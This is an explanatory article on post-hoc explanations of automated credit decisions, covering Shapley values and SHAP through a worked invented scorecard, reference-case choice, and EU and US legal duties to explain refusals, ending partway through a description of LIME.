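# Explaining individual algorithmic decisions after the fact: methods, and their limits when the model changes

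## What it means to explain one automated decision

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system produced a particular result for a particular person, such as why a bank's model turned down one loan application. Some models are simple enough that anyone can follow the calculation, but many are not. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanation, a set of procedures for explaining a trained model's output without simplifying the model itself. These procedures make up a large part of explainable AI (XAI). Each explanation describes the model in use at the time of the decision and may not hold for the model that later replaces it.

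### From features to a decision

Most systems that decide about people work in two steps. The model combines its inputs, called features, into a single number, the score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The US bank regulator FDIC describes how this works in credit card lending in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examination manual whose text dates from March 2007. The lender adds up points for items on the application, such as income and length of employment, and extends credit only if the total reaches a cut-off score. Each bank sets its own cut-off and can change it. A bank that wants to grow may lower the cut-off and accept more bad loans.

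The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the rule with the fewest expected errors predicts repayment whenever the probability of repayment is above one half, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Unequal costs move the threshold. Approving an applicant who will repay with probability *p* costs the lender (1 − *p*)*D* on average, where *D* is its loss on a loan that goes bad. Refusing costs *pR* on average, where *R* is the profit the lender forgoes by refusing someone who would have repaid. Approving therefore costs less when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*). If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold is 0.8.

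Most credit scores only rank applicants, as the FDIC points out. They are not usually probabilities, so a bank has to compare them with observed defaults to learn what risk a given score represents. As long as higher scores go with higher repayment rates, a cut-off in points separates applicants the same way as a cut-off in probability.

An invented lender supplies the example from here on. Its numbers are made up and come from no real scorecard. Version 1 of its system uses three features: income in thousands, debt as a percentage of income, and months since the last missed payment. ("Version" here means one fixed state of the whole decision system: trained model, data processing and threshold.) The formula is:

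score = 500 + 2 × income − 2 × debt + 5 × months, minus a further 60 if debt is above 40 and months are below 12

The lender approves at 560 or more. The applicant has an income of 40, debt of 50, and missed a payment 6 months ago.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Points | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | fixed | +500 | 500 |
| Income | 2 × 40 | +80 | 580 |
| Debt | −2 × 50 | −100 | 480 |
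| Months since last missed payment | 5 × 6 | +30 | 510 |
| Penalty | debt above 40 and months below 12 | −60 | 450 |

The score is 450, and the lender refuses the loan because its threshold is 560. With a threshold of 440, the same score would have led to an approval. A full answer to "Why was I refused?" therefore has to explain both why the score was 450 and why the lender set the threshold at 560. Explanation methods deal almost entirely with the score. The lender's management chooses the threshold, so analyzing the applicant's income or debt cannot explain it.

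Most of the table is easy to explain because each line depends on one feature at most. The exception is the penalty, which disappears if either debt falls to 40 or months reach 12, so it can't be attributed to either feature alone. Lowering debt from 50 to 40 raises the score by 80, with 20 from the debt term and 60 from removing the penalty. Raising months from 6 to 12 while debt stays at 50 raises the score by 90, with 30 from the months term and the same 60 from the penalty. Making both changes raises the score by 110, not 170, because the penalty can be removed only once.

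Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is what makes explanation hard. Giving each feature its own share of the result requires allocating those 60 points, and the formula does not determine how. Version 1 has only one interaction, which is visible in the formula, but a trained model with hundreds of features may contain many that nobody wrote down.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output for one case, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. Someone who has been refused a loan needs a local explanation, because a general statement about the model can be false for every applicant. For example, two groups of equal size might all have debt of 50, but one group missed a payment 6 months ago and the other 20 months ago. Cutting debt to 40 raises each applicant's score by 80 points in the first group and 20 in the second. The average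 gain is 50 points, but no applicant would gain that amount. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warns in *Annexe 3*, a table of explanation methods, that plots of a feature's average effect can hide real differences between parts of the data.

Version 1 is short enough to read directly, so its applicant needs only a copy of the formula, not a post-hoc method. It is a useful example because the right answer is known, and a reader can check any explanation of it by hand. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, calls such models interpretable by design, meaning that the developer restricts training to forms people can read, such as a very short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. Molnar also thinks the boundary of this category is blurry. A regression with hundreds of features is readable one coefficient at a time but hardly as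 a whole, and a reader must convert the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, before learning much from them.

Post-hoc methods let the developer use whatever model predicts best, but the explanation comes from a second procedure, which can be wrong about that model. One common approach fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The ICO notes that surrogates often fail to capture interactions because they have to stay simple enough for people to understand. A surrogate that gave each feature one fixed weight could not represent version 1's penalty separately, and would have to spread its 60 points over debt and months.

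Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods work for any model because they only submit altered inputs and compare the outputs. Others are model-specific and need the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network.

Querying reveals a fair amount about version 1. Raising income from 40 to 41 moves the score from 450 to 452, so an extra thousand of income adds 2 points. Raising months from 6 to 12 instead moves the score from 450 to 540, a gain of 90 points. Another pair of queries, with debt at 40, is needed to show that the same six months then add only 30 points, so something links months to debt. This assumes that the system returns the score. If it returns only "approved" or "refused", the queries at 450, 452 and 540 all come back as refusals and the investigator learns very little.

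An applicant can rarely query a lender's model, let alone inspect its weights. Lenders have reasons to keep their models private, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing people from gaming the system. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that an explanation can usefully state how a decision depended on facts about the person without revealing the model's internal logic.

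### Three questions a person may ask

Wachter and colleagues started from what the affected person wants from an explanation, and named three aims: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what could change to get a better result in future. Lenders' legal obligations to address each of these aims vary.

For the applicant, the table above answers "why this result?" about as fully as anything could, apart from the choice of threshold.

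An explanation of a decision does not establish whether the decision was wrong. Suppose the lender's file says the last missed payment was 6 months ago, when it was actually 26. The sum in the table still adds up correctly, but with the true value the penalty no longer applies, the score is 610, and the lender should have approved the loan. Bad data is only one way a decision can be wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares the actual decision with two standards. The first is the decision that the person's true features would warrant if the lender knew the real probability of repayment. The second is the decision that fits whether the person would have repaid. A refusal can meet the first standard and fail the second, because some people with a low probability of repayment do repay.

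Model multiplicity makes the question harder still, because many models can be equally accurate overall but differ on individual cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how, in lending, one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, which gives the applicant some reason to doubt the refusal.

The question "What would change it?" needs a different sort of answer. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The invented applicant would score exactly 560 with an income of 95 and everything else unchanged.

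That statement about income is true of version 1 whether or not the file contains an error, so it doesn't help the applicant discover one. Wachter and colleagues hoped that explanations of this form could serve all three aims, but later writers doubt it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that they are an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute the problem to opposite assumptions, because a person who asks how to get a different result next time accepts the decision as valid, while a person who contests it presumes that it may be mistaken. A lender that answers every refusal with advice on raising income does not address whether the refusal was right.

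### What the lender must record

To answer any of these questions a year later, a lender must have recorded the applicant's feature values (40, 50 and 6), the version in use (version 1) and the threshold (560) when it made the decision. If any part of the system draws random numbers, the lender must also have recorded the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its draws.

The feature values have to be the ones the model used. Debt as a percentage of income, for example, is calculated from an income figure that someone may later correct, and the corrected file would then no longer reproduce the score of 450. The threshold should be recorded separately, even though it is part of the version, because banks adjust cut-offs without retraining the model. The record format in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) includes the model version,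 the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final label, because a reviewer must be able to reconstruct the policy as well as the score.

Version 1 involves no chance, so its record has no seed. Other systems fill in missing values at random, and language models choose words partly at random. A program that takes its seed from the clock will run differently each time. Without a record of the seed, nobody can repeat the original run, and an outsider can't tell whether the operator reran the program until it produced the result they wanted. Training also uses seeds. Freiesleben and colleagues count them among the arbitrary choices that determine which of many equally defensible models a lender ends up with, so the training seed belongs in the version's documentation.

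When a record is written matters as much as what it contains. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) add in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that the log must capture what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. They do not want organisations to log everything, since irrelevant data can overwhelm a reviewer and stored personal details are a privacy risk. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require a first group of high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically.

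Automatic checks on such records catch only some defects. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 copies of three synthetic decision records and ran them through a program that checks whether a record has the required format. The program rejected every copy with a missing required field and accepted all the rest. Re-running the decision is a stronger test. An auditor can put 40, 50 and 6 into version 1 and see whether 450 comes out, and a mismatch would expose a wrong version or an altered entry. A match would not show whether the applicant's last missed payment was really 6 months ago.

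## Deciding what the explanation has to answer

With a complete record, a lender can reproduce the score of 450 and show where every point came from. It still has to decide whether to give the applicant the whole table, a short list of reasons, or just the income that would have been enough. The law settles part of that choice. The most detailed guidance in Europe comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

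### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that CK already had everything it was required to give her, namely her score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting".

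A federal court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had received enough information. She took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For the invented lender, that list would include the points table above and the limits of 40 for debt and 12 for months. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

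The Vienna court had grounds for suspicion because the information CK received described her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires, and that court answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

Dun & Bradstreet had only produced the score, and the operator had refused the contract. The agency still owed an explanation because of an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held there that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency can therefore have a duty to explain a decision without knowing enough to do so. If an agency calculates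 the score of 450 and a lender sets the threshold of 560, the agency can't tell the applicant what income would have been enough unless it knows the threshold.

### What "the logic involved" means

The Court of Justice read Article 15(1)(h) as a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, so they have to be able to understand which of their data the system used. The company has to explain the system even if it is complex.

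The Court ruled that sending a bare "complex mathematical formula" or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Version 1's one-line formula might still be acceptable, but an applicant would learn nothing from a neural network's weights. A lender that uses such a network needs a post-hoc explanation, although the Court did not name or approve any method.

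The word "actually" matters as much as the demand for brevity. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profile differed from the result the agency reported to CK, the agency must explain the difference. A post-hoc explanation that is readable but misdescribes the model would fail the same requirement. Fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the model does, is therefore a legal matter as well as a technical one.

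In the passage most relevant to the choice of method, the Court said that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could truthfully say that an income of 95 instead of 40 would have brought the score to 560, or that a debt of 40 combined with 12 months since the last missed payment would have done so. The judgment gives no rule for choosing between these explanations.

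This passage allows national courts to accept counterfactuals as sufficient, but does not make them sufficient everywhere. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is more cautious, saying only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". There is also a tension within the judgment, because the applicant must be able to understand which data the system used, and a counterfactual about income alone leaves out debt and payment history. A lender would be safer also listing the features and how each one counted.

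People have a different right for checking whether the data are correct. The Court placed it in the opening words of Article 15(1), which entitle people to access their personal data. The applicant in the earlier example could use that right to discover the misrecorded missed payment.

### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a national law cannot set the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

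This gives lenders a practical reason to prefer explanations of single cases. Telling an applicant that an income of 95 would have been enough reveals one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, while disclosing the formula reveals the whole boundary. The expert's list of other scores raises a harder problem, because it contains data about other people. An authority can inspect such a list in private and check the company's explanation against it, even if the applicant can't.

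### Two further European duties

The GDPR right to an explanation is certain to apply only where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
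| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision; a chance to respond; a review by a person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

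If a loan officer looks at version 1's score, reads the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive still applies because the assessment involved automated processing. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home, and EU member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

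Article 18(8) also requires an explanation of how the score affected the decision, which the usual methods do not provide. An attribution can divide version 1's score among income, debt and payment history, but it can't show whether the officer would have approved the loan at 555. To explain that, the lender has to describe its own procedure. The same is true of Article 86, because "the role of the AI system" depends on how the organisation works.

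Annex III includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness and systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. Article 86 may still add little for a refused borrower, because it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive now provides much of it. Article 86 is likely to matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejected based on a scoring system's output.

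### Does the AI Act's delay cover Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

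Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies, and the postponement does not mention it, so the article keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. On the text alone, the right to an explanation is already in force.

A lender would have two good objections to that. First, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which defines them, has been postponed. Second, Article 111(2) largely exempts operators of systems already in service before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, unless a system's design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes the businesses that use a system as well as those that build it. Every scoring system in use today predates those rules, so if the exemption covers Article 86, the right will apply to almost no systems until then.

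The recital explaining the exemption deals mainly with certification and the duties of providers, so an affected person arguably keeps their right. The postponement does not formally delay Article 86, but an applicant who relied on it before December 2027 would be taking a risk. After that date, a model update could bring an old system under the Act if it amounted to a significant redesign.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

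The American duty is older and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks for them. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Telling the applicant that a score of 450 fell short of the required 560 would not satisfy it, because under Regulation B, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

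The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice from the invented lender could therefore list "debt relative to income" and "recent missed payment" without giving any numbers. The European rules, as the Court of Justice now interprets them, require more.

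The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This is a simple form of feature attribution with a reference case, and the choice of comparison group affects the answer. Income added 80 points to the applicant's score, but it can still be a principal reason for refusal if people who only just passed usually earned many more points from it. The method also assumes that every factor earns points of its own, so it cannot assign version 1's shared 60-point penalty.

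In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued two circulars on complex models. One stated that lenders using such models must still give specific reasons. The other warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, though the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

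The withdrawal removed only the agency's written view of how the duty to state reasons applies to models that are hard to understand. It did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for such models. A lender that uses one still has to state the reasons for a refusal, even if it cannot find out why an applicant was refused.

### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

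None of these laws specifies a technique. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to address this by scoring ten widely used methods. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms and focused on the algorithms cited in at least ten of the surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it lists only features that influenced the output, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how short the explanation is.

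A legal expert among the authors then decided which properties each part of the Act demands. For Article 86, they required a faithful, stable and short explanation of a single case, with some weight on resistance to manipulation. Each method's compliance score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, with a maximum of 1. The authors excluded methods of the wrong type, such as partial dependence plots, which show only a feature's average effect.

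SHAP, which divides a score among the features, came first for Article 86 with 0.80. Anchors, which looks for a short rule that keeps the decision the same, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals, and CEM, which looks for the smallest set of features that would preserve or change a result, tied with RuleSHAP in the published ratings. LIME, a well-known method that fits a local surrogate, came last among the eligible methods at 0.40. SHAP also came first for the Act's rules on technical documentation and on information for the businesses that use a system.

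SHAP's first place in this scheme is fairly secure, since changing any single rating by one point would not remove it, but the places below it are not. Sovrano and colleagues gave CEM the lowest possible mark for stability, and raising that mark from 1 to 2 would lift CEM to 0.71, above Anchors. They tested how sensitive their results were to changes of up to 0.2 in the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings of the methods, which are less firmly grounded. ChatGPT drafted the first set of ratings from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then changed every rating after reviewing the literature. They ran no new experiments on the methods and have not yet tried the scores in a real deployment.

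The legal side also involves judgment. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not mention stability or resistance to manipulation, which the authors drew from their reading of the Act as a whole. The ranking also leaves out the system's role in the procedure, which Article 86 does mention but none of the ten methods can describe. The authors warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Their ranking is a reasonable argument for considering SHAP first to explain why a particular result came out, provided the lender checks the explanation against its own model.

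### Matching duties to methods

All four duties concern a decision the lender has already made. US law requires the reasons for the refusal, and Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice's remark about different data concerns what "would have" happened. The Consumer Credit Directive goes furthest by giving the applicant a right to a review that can replace the refusal with an approval, though the applicant has no right to the loan itself.

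None of the four duties guarantees a future result. If the lender tells the applicant that an income of 95 would have been enough, and she returns a year later earning that amount, these duties do not require the lender to approve her under a new version of the model.

The table pairs each duty with the three questions from the previous section. "Optional" marks an answer that the duty does not clearly require but that a lender could usefully give.

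| Duty | Why this result? | Was it wrong? | What would change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Feature attribution, with a list of the data used | Access to the data under the opening words of Article 15(1), then a re-run of the recorded version | Counterfactual explanation, which a national court may accept as sufficient |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Feature attribution, with an account of how much the score influenced the decision | Review by a person who has the file and the record | Counterfactual explanation (optional) |
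| AI Act, Article 86 | Feature attribution or an anchor, with a description of the system's role | Re-run of the recorded version (optional) | Counterfactual explanation (optional) |
| US Regulation B | Feature attribution, reduced to the principal reasons | Comparison of the stated reasons with the applicant's own records (optional) | Counterfactual explanation (optional) |

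## Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for one output. The points table for version 1 is almost a feature attribution, but it doesn't divide the 60-point joint penalty between debt and months, and it measures everything from zero instead of against other borrowers. An attribution method must specify how to split the joint points and whom to compare the applicant with.

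### The Shapley value

Take as the comparison an approved borrower, P, with an income of 50, debt of 30 and 24 months since the last missed payment. P scores 660, which is 210 more than the applicant. P is the reference case, the real or average case against which an attribution measures a person's features. (Many papers call it the baseline.)

One way to divide the 210 points is to change P's features to the applicant's values one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of each move depends on the order of the changes. Changing debt from 30 to 50 lowers the score by 40 points if months are still at 24, but by 100 if months have already fallen to 6, because the change then triggers the penalty.

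In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published an answer to a similar problem in game theory: how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. He averaged each person's contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled. For a feature *i*, the formula is:

share of *i* = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the size of that group. *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference case's. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With three features, it is 1/3 when *S* is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when *S* contains only one of them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit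 Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule from scratch for refused loans.

Version 1 requires eight scores.

| Features changed from P's values to the applicant's | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None (P) | 660 |
| Income | 640 |
| Debt | 620 |
| Months | 570 |
| Income and debt | 600 |
| Income and months | 550 |
| Debt and months | 470 |
| All three (the applicant) | 450 |

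The share for debt is:

1/3 × (620 − 660) + 1/6 × (600 − 640) + 1/6 × (470 − 570) + 1/3 × (450 − 550) = −70

The same calculation gives −20 for income and −120 for months. Without the penalty, debt would account for −40 and months for −90, so the calculation assigns 30 points of the penalty to each of them.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap, here −210.
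- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two parts, a feature's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, and its reasoning works on version 1 without the formula. Additivity means the penalty can be treated separately. Income never affects the penalty, so it gets no share. Debt and months trigger the penalty only together, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency sets each share at −30. The equal split therefore comes from an axiom about fairness, and no test of the model could show that a split of −40 and −20 was false.

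### How SHAP turns a prediction into a game

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version of this idea SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Other researchers had already explained predictions with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all give explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions within that form:

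- Local accuracy: the starting value and the shares add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets nothing.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the game needs a rule for absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output for someone who shares the applicant's values for the features in *S*. It goes from the average prediction for everybody, when *S* is empty, to the applicant's own prediction, when *S* contains every feature. Because this expectation is hard to calculate, they suggested approximating it by filling in the absent features from other people's records, as if the features were unrelated. The eight scores above use a single record, P's, to fill them in.

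Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one puzzle, three men together earned $1 for each question the top scorer got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5, and the Shapley shares are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers among the 52 participants given this puzzle, and the 30 given another, agreed with SHAP much more than with rival methods. This is modest support, because the puzzles were small and a borrower may still misread an attribution from a model with hundreds of features.

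### Exact and approximate calculation

The number of feature combinations grows from 8 with three features to more than a million with 20. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains a shortcut for models made of decision trees. The calculation follows the applicant's branch wherever a tree splits on a known feature. Where the tree splits on an absent feature, the calculation averages the results from both branches, weighted by how much of the training data went each way.

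Version 1's penalty can be written as a tree that splits first on debt above 40 and then on months below 12. Suppose 30% of past borrowers had debt above 40, and half of those had missed a payment in the past 12 months. If neither feature is known, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 points. It is 30 points if only the applicant's debt is known, 18 if only her months are known, and 60 if both are. Averaging the change each feature makes over the two orders in which they can become known gives debt 31.5 points and months 19.5, which add up to the 51 points between 9 and 60. Debt gets the larger share because only 30% of borrowers meet the debt condition, while half of those who do also meet the months condition.

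Repeating this for every combination would still be slow. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which tracks all the combinations at once as it moves down a tree. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the direct method has a factor of *M* × 2^*M* in place of the squared depth, where *M* is the number of features. With 20 features and trees 6 levels deep, Tree SHAP reduces this factor from about 21 million to 36. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced it further, from the square of the depth to the depth.

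For other kinds of model, a program can draw random orders of the inputs and average each input's contribution across them. The estimate is right on average, and its variance halves when the number of orders doubles. Two runs with different seeds give slightly different shares, so the lender should record the seed and the number of orders.

### Choosing the reference case

Q is another approved borrower, with an income of 60, debt of 45, 14 months since the last missed payment and a score of 600.

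| Reference case | Income | Debt | Months | Total gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P (score 660) | −20 | −70 | −120 | −210 |
| Q (score 600) | −40 | −10 | −100 | −150 |

Comparing the applicant with Q instead of P moves debt from second reason to last, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Q's debt is also above 40, so the penalty depends only on months, which account for all 60 points. A US lender giving two principal reasons would name months and debt after a comparison with P, but months and income after a comparison with Q.

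Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit files. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her delinquency was the largest reason for the refusal when the comparison group was a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Her revolving credit use became the largest reason when the group was passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average.

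*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference deliberately, because the reference is part of the question. "Why was I refused when P was approved?" and "Why was I refused when Q was approved?" have different answers. Nair and colleagues list options for a lender that include an applicant with near-perfect values, one with median values, and the closest point at which the applicant would have passed. The commentary on Regulation B also allows a comparison with all applicants, but those who only just passed are a better reference for explaining a refusal, since the average applicant may also have been refused.

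The choice of reference case gives the lender a lot of control over the explanation. It could choose a case with an income of 95, debt of 50 and 6 months, which scores exactly 560. Income would then be assigned the whole gap of 110 points, and debt and months would be assigned none. A lender that chose the reference case after seeing the application could pick the reason it preferred, so it should set the rule for choosing in advance and disclose it to the applicant.

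Using many reference cases makes the result depend less on any one borrower. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the correct attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member. For P and Q together, that is −30 for income, −40 for debt and −110 for months. Averaging the borrowers first gives the wrong shares. The averaged person, with an income of 55, debt of 37.5 and 19 months, scores 630, the same as the average of P's and Q's scores, but the shares become −30, −55 and −95. The penalty causes this error, which would not occur with a purely linear formula.

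The result also depends on whether the lender divides the score or the decision. Suppose it divides the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Compared with P, months account for two thirds of the refusal, and income and debt for one sixth each, even though debt lowered the score by 50 points more than income did. These shares also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 460, only the combination of all three of the applicant's values would lead to refusal, so each feature would account for one third.

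### Correlated features and implausible people

Six of the eight scores in the comparison with P are for mixtures of P's inputs and the applicant's, such as P's debt with the applicant's payment record. These mixtures may not match any real person. This isn't a problem in version 1, because its formula is known for every input. But a trained model is reliable only for inputs like those it was trained on, and some of these mixtures are impossible.

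Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of credit limit, balance and utilization (the balance divided by the limit). Someone who owes 9,000 on a limit of 10,000 has a utilization of 90%. Changing only the utilization to a reference case's 20% creates a record that nobody could have, but the model still scores it, and the attribution includes that score in its average. Dishonest developers can use such records to hide how a model treats real people. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the problem by replacing all three fields together.

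The interventional, or marginal, approach fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlations between them. The conditional approach keeps the correlations by averaging only over people who match the applicant on the known features, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every borrower is identical either to P or to the applicant, in equal numbers, so that the average score is 555. If the lender breaks the correlations, the applicant's gap of −105 splits into −10 for income, −35 for debt and −60 for months. If it keeps them, each feature gets −35, because learning any one of them reveals which kind of borrower she is. Now suppose the two kinds also differ in a fourth feature that the model ignores, such as the brand of their phone. Phone brand gets zero under the interventional approach, but −26.25 under the conditional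 one, the same as each feature the model uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) demonstrates this effect in a linear model, where the conditional approach credits an unused feature as much as the used feature it correlates with.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither approach is right in general. The interventional approach, which breaks the correlations between inputs, describes the model, while keeping the correlations describes patterns in the data. The interventional approach is safer for explaining a refusal to an applicant, because Regulation B requires reasons that relate to factors the lender actually scored, which excludes a phone brand that the model ignores.

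*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. The approach also avoids scoring borrowers who could not exist. However, the lender must know how the features vary together, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes is usually unknown and must be estimated. Estimation is harder when data is sparse. If a lender records income to the penny, the applicant may be the only person with her exact income, and the "average" for people like her then comes from a single record. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

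### LIME

A year before SHAP, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has no reference case. Instead, it describes how the model behaves near the applicant, in five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person can read, such as which words appear in a text.
2. Make many altered copies of the case.
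3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
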